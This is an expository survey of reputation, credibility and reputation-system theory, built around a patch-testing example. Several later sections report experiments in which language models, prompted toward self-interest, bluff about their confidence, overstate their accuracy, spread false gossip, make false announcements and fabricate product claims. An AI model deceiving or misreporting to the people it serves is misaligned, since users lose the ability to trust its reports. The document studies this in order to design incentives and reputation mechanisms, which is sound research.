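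Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, tested the theory with a lending game. Schmidt (1994), in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, gives the payoffs for one version. A lender gets 40 if the borrower repays, loses 100 if the borrower defaults, and gets 10 if it doesn't lend. Lending is therefore worthwhile if the probability of repayment is above 110/140, about 0.79, which is almost the same threshold as in the patch example. The borrower gets 150 by defaulting, 60 by repaying and 10 without a loan. Each borrower met eight lenders in turn, and every lender knew what had happened in earlier rounds.

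The experimenters gave 33% of the borrowers payoffs that made repaying their best choice. In equilibrium, the other borrowers always repay in the first three rounds. They repay about 80% of the time in the fourth round, 44% in the seventh if they still get a loan, and never in the eighth.

After many repetitions, people played roughly this way, but borrowers repaid more often and for longer than predicted. Camerer and Weigelt could explain this by supposing that lenders already believed about 17% of ordinary borrowers would repay anyway. They got a similar figure in sessions where no borrower had the special payoffs, but each estimate came from only one round of the data. Schmidt describes a later experiment by Neral and Ochs that fits the theory less well. Neral and Ochs reduced the borrowers' gain from defaulting, which in theory should have left borrowers' behaviour unchanged and made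 lenders lend less often. Neither prediction was correct, and no prior belief about borrowers could account for the results. The experiments therefore support the general pattern of early repayment and late default, but not the exact equilibrium.

### Friends and enemies

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) applies this reasoning to a sender of reports, which may be a friend that wants what the receiver wants or an enemy that wants the opposite. In each round, the sender learns a fact and makes a report, and the receiver acts and then finds out the truth. A friend always tells the truth. An enemy that lies is exposed, and the receiver ignores it from then on, as in any game where one side's gain is the other's loss. An enemy therefore tells the truth until it would gain more from a lie than from keeping its reputation.

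If h is the receiver's probability that the sender is a friend and q is the probability that an enemy would tell the truth, then after a true report

new h = h / (h + (1 − h)q).

Suppose the receiver starts at even odds and an enemy would lie 30% of the time, so q is 0.7. One true report raises h from 0.5 to 0.59, and five raise it to 1/(1 + 0.7⁵), or 0.86. In the patch example, only reports on bad patches count, because a sender that profits from installations has no reason to lie about good ones. If 40% of patches are bad, the receiver would need to see about 12 or 13 patches to get five reports that count.

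A two-round game shows how the enemy's choice depends on the stakes. The right share of servers to patch is either all or none, with equal probability. The receiver chooses a share a and loses the stake multiplied by the squared error in a. The enemy gains whatever the receiver loses. An exposed enemy gets a quarter of the stake in the last round, because the receiver ignores it and chooses a half. An enemy with a reputation h above a half lies in the last round and gets h² times the stake. A reputation of 0.86 is therefore worth about 0.73 − 0.25 = 0.48 of the last round's stake.

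In the first round, if the receiver expects even an enemy to tell the truth, it believes the report completely, so a lie would win the enemy the whole current stake. The enemy therefore tells the truth for certain only if the current stake is less than 0.48 times the final one. The table also gives the equilibrium for larger current stakes, starting from h = 0.86.

| Current stake ÷ last stake | How often an enemy lies now | h after a true report |
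|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.48 | Never | 0.86 |
| 0.75 | 58% | 0.93 |
| 1.05 or more | Always | 1 |

In the first row, a true report doesn't raise h, because an enemy would have made the same report. A long record of true reports on minor matters can therefore leave h unchanged.

Now suppose the sender from the patch example has five accurate reports on bad patches behind it, and reports "passed" for a patch that could do unusual damage. Installing a good patch still gains 10. The loss at which the receiver should stop relying on the report depends on what the record shows and on what a strategic sender would do now:

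| Assumption | h | Odds that the patch is good after "passed" | Largest loss worth risking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strategic sender still passes only 30% of bad patches | 0.86 | 35 | 347 |
| It passed 30% before, but passes every bad patch at this stake | 0.86 | 10.4 | 104 |
| It would never have lied at the earlier stakes, but lies now | 0.50 | 3 | 30 |

In the second case, a receiver that assumed the old rate of lying would take risks more than three times too large. In the third case, the receiver shouldn't rely on the report even for an ordinary patch, where the loss is 40.

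### Honest mistakes and fading reputations

In Sobel's model, a single lie exposes an enemy because a friend never makes a mistake. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, studied senders whose information is unreliable, such as financial insiders, so an opportunist can mislead people repeatedly without anyone finding out for certain. Suppose a friend's reports are wrong 10% of the time and an enemy's 30%. If h, the probability that the sender is a friend, starts at 0.50, five accurate reports raise it to 0.78, and one false report then cuts it to 0.54. Five more accurate reports raise it to 0.80.

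Schmidt reaches a similar result for lending by assuming that people sometimes make mistakes, such as forgetting to post a cheque. A lender that allows for such mistakes may give more time after a missed payment to a borrower with a good record, but not to one with a bad record. However, a lender or a receiver of test reports that expects more honest mistakes will also excuse more dishonesty.

Over a long enough series of reports, though, an enemy's error rate reveals its lies. Suppose a friend's reports are wrong 5% of the time and an enemy's 10%, and the receiver starts out 90% sure that an enemy is a friend. After roughly 200 reports, it will typically be 90% sure of the opposite. In 2004, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson proved more generally that when others observe a player's conduct imperfectly, the player can't permanently keep a reputation for conduct it would have no reason to continue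 if they knew its type. Once receivers are almost certain that a sender is honest, another false report barely changes their minds, so the sender has little reason not to lie, and its lies gradually reveal its type.

The theorem concerns the very long run, and a sender may profit from its reputation for years before then. It also doesn't apply to a sender that reports accurately because it is liable for outages, since that sender would keep reporting accurately even if everyone knew it was strategic.

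### Honest senders that distort their reports

Sobel, like Benabou and Laroque, assumed that a friend tells the truth, but Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, asked whether a friend would choose to do so. In his model, an adviser gets imperfect information about which of two states is true. A good adviser shares the decision-maker's aims, while a biased one always wants a higher action, such as a wider rollout of a patch. Because biased advisers recommend the higher action more often, recommending it damages an adviser's reputation even when the advice turns out to be right.

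Suppose a patch is equally likely to be good or bad, the sender's tests are right 90% of the time, and the sender is equally likely to be good or biased. A good sender reports its test results, and a biased one always reports "passed".

| Report | Patch turns out to be | Probability that the sender is good (0.50 before) |
|---|---|---|
| "Passed" | Good | 0.47 |
| "Passed" | Bad | 0.09 |
| "Failed" | Good or bad | 1.00 |

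A good sender whose tests passed can therefore improve its reputation by reporting "failed". With Morris's payoffs and these numbers, it will do so if the next decision matters about 14 times as much as this one. It does this for the receiver's benefit, because a better reputation lets it give more useful advice later. But the receiver then learns less about the patch from "failed", since good senders also say it when their tests passed. Morris proves that when a good adviser cares enough about its reputation, the only equilibrium is babbling.

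In this model, concern for reputation also makes biased advisers lie less and helps the decision-maker learn which advisers are biased. Whether these benefits outweigh the harm done by good advisers' lies depends on the model's parameters. When the harm is larger, the decision-maker would gain by committing not to hold early advice against the adviser.

Senders that want to look competent have a different reason to distort their reports. Morris credits Scharfstein and Stein with observing that managers who want to seem clever will sometimes say what people expect, and lists Ottaviani and Sørensen among the economists who developed the idea. Suppose 90% of patches are good. Half of all testers are experts whose tests are always right, the others' tests are no better than a coin toss, and no tester knows which kind it is. A patch that fails a test still has a 75% chance of being good. If receivers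 expect honest reports, a report that matches the outcome raises the probability that the tester is an expert from 0.5 to 0.67, while a mismatch lowers it to 0. The tester therefore does better to report "passed" even when the test fails.

Every tester then reports "passed" and the receiver learns nothing. An honest "failed" would have lowered the receiver's belief from 0.9 to 0.75, below the 0.8 it needs to install the patch. The receiver would gain an average of 5.75 per patch with honest reports, compared with 5 when it installs everything.

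Reputation does the most damage when the receiver can refuse to deal with the sender. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) cites a model by Ely and Välimäki in which a mechanic can show good work only to customers who hire him. Dishonest mechanics always recommend an expensive repair, so an honest one who worries about his reputation will avoid recommending it even when the car needs it. Customers who foresee this have no reason to hire him, and he can lose all his business and any chance to prove himself.

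### When both honesty and ability are unknown

Arghal and colleagues designed a confidence game that combines several of these problems. A user can do a task personally, which always works but takes effort worth 0.5, or pay an AI agent 0.1 to try it. A completed task is worth 1. The agent knows whether the task is easy for it, with an 85% chance of success, or hard, with a 15% chance. It reports high or low confidence and gets the fee whenever the user delegates, even if it fails. The user should delegate if the chance of success is above 60%.

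The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or strategic, or whether it is able (80% of tasks are easy for it) or less able (20% are). One observation can make the user think better of the agent's honesty but worse of its ability, or the reverse. For example, if strategic agents always report high confidence, a report of low confidence reveals that the agent is honest but also suggests that it is less able. The user sees the agent succeed or fail only after delegating, so an agent that expects to fail can keep the user from seeing it fail by persuading the user not to delegate.

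Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in the two-round version, under mild restrictions on which equilibria count. If the user expected every agent to report honestly, the user would take high confidence to mean an easy task and blame any failure on bad luck. A strategic agent with a hard task would then bluff, because it could report high confidence, take the fee and keep its reputation even if it failed. The user's expectation would therefore be wrong.

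How much the agent bluffs depends on how much it has to lose. Take a user who delegates only after a report of high confidence:

- **The agent's reputation would survive a failure.** The agent reports high confidence on every hard task.
- **One failure would end the user's trust.** Bluffing earns the current fee for certain and loses the next one with probability 0.85. The agent bluffs on every hard task if the current fee matters to it more than 0.85 times as much as the next. If it is more patient, it bluffs on only some of them.

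In the second case, how often the patient agent bluffs depends on the user's beliefs, not on exactly how patient the agent is. Similarly, in the inspection game, the receiver's payoffs determined how often the sender lied.

An agent may also report low confidence on an easy task, but only if the user considers a low report at least as good a sign as a high one. Honest agents use the reports with their usual meaning, so strategic agents can reverse that meaning only if the user thinks fewer than half of agents are honest.

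### A language model in the agent's role

Arghal and colleagues then had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, play the agent in the first round. They told the model its true chance of success, so any false report had to come from its incentives rather than poor self-knowledge. They varied the user's beliefs about the agent and the weight on the current fee, and collected 3,999 valid reports.

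The model reported high confidence on 56% of tasks it had been told it would probably fail, and on 98% of the easy ones. If every agent behaved like this, high confidence would be only about 1.8 times as likely on an easy task as on a hard one, below the ratio of 2.67 that the receiver needs in the patch example.

The prompt behind the 56% figure told the model that it was a strategic agent, that its report need not match the truth and that it should maximise its fees, so the figure doesn't measure how often the model would bluff without such instructions. The rate also varied with the prompt's wording, from 56% to 86% across five versions.

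Even so, the model bluffed less than a fully strategic agent would. It bluffed on 72% of hard tasks in the cases where the theory predicts a bluff on every one. This seems to be because it underestimated the user's trust, not because it was reluctant to mislead, since it usually chose the report that was best by its own stated estimates. When the user was certain to delegate after a high report, the model put the chance at 68% on average. When its reputation was safe whatever happened, it expected to earn only 44% of the next round's fee.

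The researchers also tested the model on multiple-choice mathematics questions, where it had to judge its own chance of being right. Asked directly, it overstated its accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and the game's incentives raised that to 19. The gap in average confidence between right and wrong answers also fell, from 0.29 to 0.14, so a user could not correct the exaggeration by subtracting the same amount from every answer. When the model claimed at least 90% confidence, it was right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% of the time within it.

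To estimate the harm, Arghal and colleagues combined the model's reporting in the first experiment with a simulated user. A user who took the reports at face value lost 68% of what an honest agent would have added to the user's payoff. Of that loss, 71% came from information that the reports no longer contained, so even a user who knew exactly how the model reported couldn't recover it. That share was 95% when the user trusted the agent's honesty most.

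Greater ability reduced the harm but did not remove it. If all agents were strategic and none were able, a trusting user would lose more than five times what an honest agent could have added. If all were able, the user would still lose 36% of that amount. The user would break even if 64% of agents were able, and would do better without any agent if fewer were.

In these calculations, the user considers only the current task and never delegates just to learn about the agent. A user who expected many more tasks could sometimes delegate a low-stakes one after a low report to see what happened. That would make it harder for an agent to avoid being tested, but by Sobel's argument, the user would learn little from success on low-stakes tasks about how honestly the agent would report on a high-stakes one.

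## Reputation as a sanction: repeated dealings and third parties

When everyone knows that a sender is strategic, its record can't reveal any hidden honesty. The sender may still report accurately because a lie would cost it future business. Suppose a false report of "passed" gains the sender 5 once, and being believed is worth 1 to it in each later round. The receiver relies on the sender until it finds a false report, and ignores it from then on. Write δ for the sender's discount factor, which is the value today of a gain of 1 in the next round. A lie then costs the sender

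δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ).

If being believed is worth 1 per round, its discounted future value is δ/(1 − δ), which is at least 5 when the discount factor δ is at least 5/6, or about 0.83. If a lie gains G and being believed is worth v per round, future trust is worth at least as much as the lie when δ ≥ G/(G + v).

The discount factor also covers the chance that the dealings will end. A sender that cares about the future as much as the present just meets the condition if there is always a 5/6 chance of another round, or five more rounds on average.

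The receiver can sometimes deter lying by ignoring the sender temporarily. At a discount factor of 0.9, eight rounds is enough. The threat is credible because ignoring the sender means switching to babbling, which is always an equilibrium of cheap talk. The two sides could also babble from the start, so the sanction works only if both expect it to.

### Last rounds, unseen lies and mistakes

If both sides know which round is last, the sender will lie in that round. By the same backward reasoning as in the repeated trust game, the threat of punishment then fails in every earlier round too.

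Undetected lies make the condition harder to meet. If the receiver detects only one lie in four, the future business must be worth 20 instead of 5, so δ must be at least 20/21, or about 0.95.

The receiver's honest mistakes can make this condition impossible to meet. Suppose the receiver also misjudges 5% of honest reports as lies, and permanently ignores the sender after judging any report a lie, rightly or wrongly. Even an honest sender then keeps its reputation for only 20 rounds on average, so the reputation is worth at most 20. A lie raises the chance of losing it from 5% to 25%, an expected loss of at most 4. The sender gains 5 from the lie, so it will lie however patient it is. Shorter punishments don't help, because they deter even less. If the receiver misjudged only 2% of honest reports, a discount factor of about 0.975 would be enough to deter lying.

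### Changing partners

A sender with many receivers may meet each one only rarely. Suppose its discount factor is 0.95 per round and it meets each receiver every tenth round. Its discount factor between meetings with the same receiver is then 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, which is too low for the threat of losing that receiver's trust to keep it honest. If a lie to one receiver made all of them stop trusting it, the discount factor that matters would be 0.95, which is high enough for it to tell the truth.

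Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, analyse this kind of collective punishment. In their model, two honest traders earn 1 each. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns α, and the partner loses β. Two cheats earn nothing. A trader who cheats must be honest in the next round and let the new partner cheat them, after which the community forgets the matter. This is an equilibrium if δ is at least as large as both

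(α − 1)/(1 + β) and β/(1 + β).

The first condition makes cheating unprofitable, and the second makes it worthwhile for a cheater to accept the punishment. If α and β are both 2, δ must be at least 2/3. The new partner is willing to punish because it gains by cheating the cheater. Where punishing leaves the punisher worse off, as in a boycott, the community also has to punish members who don't take part.

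The traders need to know how their partners behaved in the previous round. If they know nothing about this and never meet the same person twice, cheating is the only equilibrium.

Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that a community can sometimes sustain cooperation even if its members know only what has happened to them personally. They can do this with what Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation*, call contagion strategies, in which a victim of cheating starts to cheat others, they do the same, and the breakdown eventually reaches the person who started it. Milgrom and colleagues report that Kandori considered such a system "brittle" because a minor disturbance can destroy it. If 20 senders each make an honest mistake in 5% of their reports, there is a 64% chance that at least one sets off the collapse in the first round.

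Kandori's other main result, which is more useful here, is that a community can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome if each member carries a label, such as a membership or a licence, and the community updates these labels systematically. Wolitzky (2022) argues in *Cooperation in Large Societies* that once there is slight uncertainty about the other players, communities need to punish particular individuals, which takes extensive information and communication.

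### The law merchant

Milgrom and colleagues show how a single record-keeper can supply this information. Their model draws on the law merchant, the commercial code that private judges administered in medieval Europe. These judges had little power over a merchant who had left town.

In the model, a trader can pay Q before a deal to ask the judge whether the partner has an unpaid judgment. If the partner then cheats, the trader can appeal at a cost of C, but only after having made that query. The judge, whom the model assumes to be honest and infallible, awards damages of J. Nobody can force the cheat to pay, but the judge records the debt, and other traders won't deal honestly with a debtor. Let f(J) be the total cost to the cheat of paying J, including anything lost in the transfer. The system is an equilibrium if

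(1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ the larger of α − 1 and f(C).

The damages must be high enough to deter cheating and make an appeal worthwhile, but no higher than the value of future trade, or the cheater would leave without paying. In one of the paper's examples, the system works at a discount factor of 0.9 even though cheating earns seven times as much as honest trade, a query costs a third of the honest profit, an appeal costs three times that profit, and half of any payment is lost in transfer.

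Nobody cheats in this equilibrium, so the only continuing cost is Q. If a similar registry for patch reports took 0.1 per round from the sender's earnings, the sender's discount factor would have to be at least 0.85 instead of 0.83. Traders need to know only whether someone has an unpaid judgment, not their full history. Because payment restores a trader's standing, an honest trader who occasionally received a wrong verdict would lose the damages rather than all future business.

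However, the judge may be corrupt. Milgrom and colleagues consider a judge who threatens to report a false debt unless an honest trader pays a bribe. Traders can refuse if they expect one payment to lead to endless further demands. When they refuse, the judge loses a fee by having made the threat. Milgrom and colleagues think it would be harder to stop a trader with a real debt from paying the judge to hide it. Their model has only one trading centre, so it doesn't explain how news of a cheat reaches other places.

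Historians dispute whether private judges played this role at the Champagne fairs, the trading centre that partly inspired the model. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, find that public institutions enforced contracts there. If they are right, the model still shows that a record-keeper without police powers could be enough, but the fairs are not evidence that this happened in practice.

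### Helping those who help others

Evolutionary biologists study a similar problem called indirect reciprocity, in which agents help those who have helped others. Suppose agents test one another's patches. A careful test lowers the tester's payoff by c = 1 and raises the patch owner's by b = 5, but the owner may never have a chance to return the favour.

In 1998, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed a simple rule called image scoring. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* explains that an agent's score depends only on whether it has helped, regardless of whom. Others then help agents with good scores. Suppose each agent knows a partner's record with probability q, and helps if it doesn't know. Over one turn as owner and one as tester, an agent that always helps earns b − c. An agent that never helps gets help only from those who don't know its record, and earns b(1 − q).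 Helping is therefore better if

b − c > b(1 − q), or q > c/b.

With these numbers, agents must know their partners' records more than 20% of the time. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* compares this condition to Hamilton's rule, under which natural selection favours helping a relative if relatedness is greater than c/b.

Image scoring penalises agents for enforcing it. An agent that refuses to test a known shirker's patch saves 1, but its score falls and it may lose help worth 5. *Trust and trustworthiness reputations in an investment game* (Charness, Du and Yang, 2011) describes a result by Leimar and Hammerstein that agents concerned only with their own scores can take over a population that uses image scoring. To avoid this problem, a norm has to make a refusal's effect on reputation depend on who was refused. The table compares three norms.

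| What the agent did | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good agent | Good | Good | Good |
| Refused a good agent | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helped a bad agent | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refused a bad agent | Bad | Good | Good |

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched systematically for norms that sustain cooperation. Each norm in their search assigns a verdict of good or bad to each of eight situations, defined by the helper's reputation, the recipient's reputation and whether the helper helped. It also specifies whether to help for each of the four pairs of reputations. These 12 binary choices give 2¹², or 4,096, possible norms. According to *Local reputation, local selection, and the leading eight norms*, only eight sustained cooperation and resisted rival strategies, even when agents made errors. Simple standing and stern judging are two of these "leading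 eight".

People also respond to such records in the laboratory. Charness and colleagues describe an experiment by Engelmann and Fischbacher in which helping cost 6 and gave the recipient 15. Each participant's score was public for only half of the 80 rounds, and participants helped substantially more often during those rounds. In their own trust game, Charness and colleagues found that showing trustors how often a trustee had trusted others increased their trust just as much as showing them how often that trustee had repaid.

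### When opinions differ

The leading eight rely on everyone agreeing about who is good. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* describes Ohtsuki and Iwasa's model as having a central authority that assigns reputations, much as the law merchant does. Without such an authority, one mistake can lead to further disagreements. Suppose agent A misreads what agent B did, wrongly considers B bad and refuses to help B. Agents who still consider B good will then consider A bad, and they will disagree with those who still consider A good about anyone who helps A.

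Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, simulated this problem in populations of 50 agents, who tended to imitate those who earned more. Helping lowered the helper's payoff by 1 and raised the recipient's by 5. Agents saw 90% of other agents' interactions and misread 5% of what they saw. Each of the leading eight norms competed separately against always helping and never helping. Five of the eight sustained no cooperation. Under stern judging, reputations eventually became random. Only one norm, consistent standing, was dominant, with agents using it 89% of the time. In simulations that varied the benefits, errors and visibility, the cooperation rate rarely exceeded 65% even when this norm was common.

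Researchers have since looked for norms that cope better with disagreement. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* replaces good and bad with finer grades, so a single misreading need not ruin a good reputation. Agents could also discuss their judgments with each other. *Scientists develop new and more realistic model of human interaction* (2018) reports early numerical evidence from Hilbe's team that communication reduces errors and increases cooperation.

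### Why gossip should be true

Gossip is itself a message, so the receiver needs a reason to believe it. In *Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity*, Számadó, Szalai and Scheuring (2016) extended a model of indirect reciprocity to include agents that deliberately spread false information. Agents no longer agreed about reputations, and cooperation collapsed.

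*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that honest gossip can support cooperation among self-interested agents. In its game, a donor can give up c so that a recipient gains b, and the recipient then tells everyone what the donor did. The two never meet again, and each donor becomes a recipient in the next round. If donors refuse to help anyone reported for refusing, a donor that helps loses c now but protects a benefit of b in the next round, so helping is worthwhile if the discount factor δ is at least c/b.

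In the proof, the recipient has only a weak reason to tell the truth. Its future treatment depends on others' reports of its own conduct as a donor, so lying neither helps nor harms it. A small bribe, a grudge or a wish to harm a competitor would be enough to make it lie. The law merchant has a stronger safeguard, because a victim must prove the accusation to receive damages. Online markets have similar problems with false ratings.

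### Language models that gossip

Zhu and colleagues then had groups of nine language-model agents play this game, with a cost of 1, a benefit of 5 and a discount factor of 0.99. Each group ran on one of eight models. They repeated each setting five times. Recipients wrote a public message about the donor, choosing one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism. The table shows how often donors helped.

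| Model | No gossip, no stated end | Gossip, known last round | Gossip, no stated end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 96% | 99% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 54% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 0% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking mode | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 2% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 0% | 69% |

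In theory, self-interested agents should cooperate only in the last column. The bottom four models, which the researchers classed as reasoning models, followed this pattern closely. GPT-4o Mini and Llama 4 Maverick often helped even when the game had a known last round. When the game had no stated end, the chat models helped about as often as the reasoning models, averaging 87% and 85%. The results for Gemini, Kimi and Qwen varied a lot between runs. Gossip was less effective in a second game where both players chose at the same time. When that game had no stated end, cooperation ranged from 17% for Llama to 100% for DeepSeek in thinking mode.

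These agents were following both incentives and instructions. In every prompt, they were described as rational, far-sighted and self-interested, and told to maximise their own long-run payoff. They were never told to cooperate, but when gossip was available they were told that messages might affect how others treated them later. The "infinite" games stopped after 36 rounds, as the finite ones did, so only the description of the future differed. The reasoning models could work out, or perhaps recall from textbooks, what a self-interested player should do in the game described. The experiment doesn't show that they would discover the value of a reputation from experience, or pursue their own payoff without being told to.

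Some of the gossip was false. Gemini praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had refused, and Qwen condemned a donor for refusing when the donor had helped. Cooperation survived these errors in most groups. Zhu and colleagues also added two agents that never helped, praised each other and made false accusations against the rest. With most models, the other agents still earned more than these two, because they compared the gossip with their own experience and gradually stopped helping the liars.

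The form of the gossip also affected cooperation, which fell sharply when the researchers allowed only a 1 or a 0 and didn't say which meant "good". Even after they explained the code, several models cooperated less than they did with full messages.

### Showing agents who has kept their word

A public record had less effect on honesty in a harsher game. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) gave 20 GPT-5-mini agents control of industry and armies for up to 40 turns. The agents could attack their neighbours in a network, and everyone lost if their combined activity used up a shared biosphere, which they had been misled into thinking they could restore. In the main experiment, agents announced whom they would attack next, if anyone, and some could see how often each neighbour's past announcements had matched its actions.

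Announcements were false 44% of the time when the prompt did not give permission to lie and 65% of the time when it did. Showing agents their neighbours' records left the overall rate about the same. It did reduce attacks by agents that had promised peace, but these broken promises made up at most about 2% of announcements to begin with. In most false announcements, the agent threatened an attack and then either didn't attack or attacked a different target. The researchers counted any mismatch between announcement and action as a lie, so some of these may have been changes of plan.

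Groups with access to the records also ran out of biosphere less often, in 0% of runs compared with 13% without access. The share of the biosphere left at the end rose from 40% to 54% when agents were not allowed to lie, and from 46% to 61% when they were. Bhandary and colleagues conclude that reputation made deception less effective, but they did not measure whether neighbours believed the false announcements. The agents may have used the records to choose whom to attack or how much to arm.

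In this experiment, an instruction changed how often agents lied, but a public record didn't. The discount-factor condition may explain this, since a record deters lying only if being believed later is worth more than what the lie gains now. If an agent was caught making an empty threat, its neighbours might ignore its next one, but the rules imposed no other penalty.

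## Reputation systems and the identities behind them

Reputation systems collect ratings of past dealings and combine them into a score. Even when a sender values being believed, this public record deters lying only if the ratings are accurate and the sender can't escape the record by changing its name. The system's effectiveness therefore depends on who does the rating and how hard it is to get a new identity.

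### Counting good and bad ratings

In *The Beta Reputation System*, Jøsang and Ismail (2002) proposed a score based on standard statistics. If a sender has r good ratings and s bad ones, then

score = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

This is the probability that the next dealing will go well, assuming that every success rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely before the first rating. Updating on the ratings gives a beta distribution over the success rate.

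A sender with 18 good ratings and 2 bad ones scores 19/22, or about 0.86. If the ratings cover only its "passed" reports, the score estimates the probability that a patch is good when this sender reports "passed". The score is above the 0.8 threshold, so the receiver can install the patch. But if the ratings cover all reports, a sender with 18 accurate "failed" reports and 2 false "passed" reports would also score 0.86.

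Because senders change, the system can give old ratings less weight. Suppose each new rating reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 10%. A sender whose two bad ratings are its latest then scores 0.73, while one whose two bad ratings came first scores 0.88. This weighting also limits every sender's score to at most 11/12, or about 0.92, so a receiver relying on the score alone would never install a patch that could lose it more than 110.

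The system can also give more weight to ratings of valuable transactions, which makes it harder to earn a good score on trivial ones and then exploit it. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings through honest sales and by rating each other.

Adding up ratings makes sense only if they are independent. To allow for unreliable raters, the system can discount each rating according to the rater's own record. A single good rating from a rater with r good ratings and s bad ones counts as

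2r / (3(s + 2) + 2r)

of a rating. A rater with three good ratings and no bad ones therefore has half the normal influence, and a rater with no record has none. This assumes that agents who do good work also rate others honestly.

### Trust that passes through a network

Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina applied the same assumption to a whole network in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (2003). They wanted to help users of file-sharing networks avoid computers that supplied corrupted files. In EigenTrust, each agent scores every other agent by subtracting its bad experiences with that agent from its good ones, and counts negative scores as zero. It then divides each score by the total of its scores, so that the weights it gives to others add up to 1. The table shows an example with three agents.

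| Rater | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 1 | – | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |

Every agent starts with the same trust, here 1/3. In each round, an agent's new trust is the sum of the weights that others give it, each multiplied by the rater's current trust. In the first round, A gets 1 × 1/3 from B and 0.5 × 1/3 from C, for a total of 0.5.

| Round | A | B | C |
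|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.433 | 0.067 |
| 2 | 0.467 | 0.433 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.483 | 0.423 | 0.093 |
| Limit | 0.476 | 0.429 | 0.095 |

The limit is the principal eigenvector of the table of weights, which gives the algorithm its name. These numbers are shares of a fixed total, so a receiver can't compare A's 0.476 with a reliance threshold. A is more trusted than C, but both could be reliable or both unreliable.

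Suppose C now creates an alias, D, and the two give all their weight to each other. Trust that reaches C from A never leaves the pair, so C and D eventually hold all of it. To prevent this, Kamvar and colleagues direct a fixed share of everyone's trust to a few agents chosen in advance, such as the network's founders. If that share is 20% and A is the only such agent, C has 0.086 of the trust without the alias. With the alias, C has 0.182 and D has 0.146. Adding more aliases wouldn't raise the group's combined share of 0.33, because that share depends on how much trust A gives C.

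In simulations where malicious agents acted independently, EigenTrust reduced bad downloads to about 10% of the total, even when most agents were malicious. About 5% of downloads were bad even without malicious agents, because honest users made mistakes. Kamvar and colleagues also describe an attack that exploits the algorithm's main assumption, in which some agents supply only good files and use the trust they earn to promote others that supply bad ones.

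### Ratings on eBay

In 2006, Paul Resnick and colleagues published a controlled experiment on the value of a reputation. An established eBay seller sold matched batches of vintage postcards under his usual name and under new ones. Buyers were willing to pay about 8% more when he used his usual name. In a second comparison, one or two negative ratings made no difference to what buyers would pay a new seller.

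A premium of 8% is a fairly weak deterrent. Suppose a seller who keeps a buyer's money without sending the goods loses the premium on one sale per round from then on. Under the earlier condition G/(G + v), the seller stays honest only if its discount factor is at least 1/1.08, or about 0.93. If one bad rating doesn't remove the premium, the deterrent is weaker still. The 8% figure comes from one seller of inexpensive collectables, so the premium may differ elsewhere.

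Ratings can also be inaccurate because raters fear reprisals. A buyer who expects a bad rating in return has a reason not to rate the seller. According to *Distributed Reputation Management for Electronic Commerce* (2002), an earlier study by Resnick and others found that eBay ratings were almost always positive and that buyers' and sellers' ratings of each other were highly correlated, which suggests that people returned favours and retaliated.

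In 2013, Gary Bolton, Ben Greiner and Axel Ockenfels reported laboratory tests of two remedies. One hid both ratings until both sides had submitted them, and the other let buyers rate sellers without being rated in return. They found that such changes could make ratings more accurate, increase trust and make trade more efficient. eBay had already introduced anonymous one-way ratings of sellers in 2007, and in 2008 it stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings. Neither change gives buyers a reason to rate carefully, which is the problem that peer prediction addresses.

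### Penalties based on complaints

A platform can also set penalties itself, based on complaints. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, using a simulated market where language models wrote product listings. The platform saw complaints but never learned which claims were true. The models were GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, all of which newer models have since replaced.

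Yang and colleagues first told the models to list only attributes that a product had. Under competitive pressure, the fabrication rate was still 63–80%. The researchers describe this as fabrication in most listings, but they define the rate as the share of added claims that the product's record didn't support. The prompts also conflicted. One told the model that its only objective was to beat competitors, and another told it to ignore "generic disclaimers". Of six wordings of the honesty instruction, only a warning about penalties made a large difference, and only for GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini.

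Their penalty system, CARP, gives each seller a reputation R between 0 and 1. After each round,

new R = R + ρ(1 − R) − P

P = c(1 + λR) × max(0, D − τ),

with the result kept between 0 and 1. The terms are:

- ρ is the rate at which a damaged reputation recovers.
- P is the penalty, and c sets its overall strength.
- D is the seller's complaint rate.
- τ is the complaint rate that the platform forgives, because even honest sellers get some mistaken complaints. In the simulation it was about 0.075.
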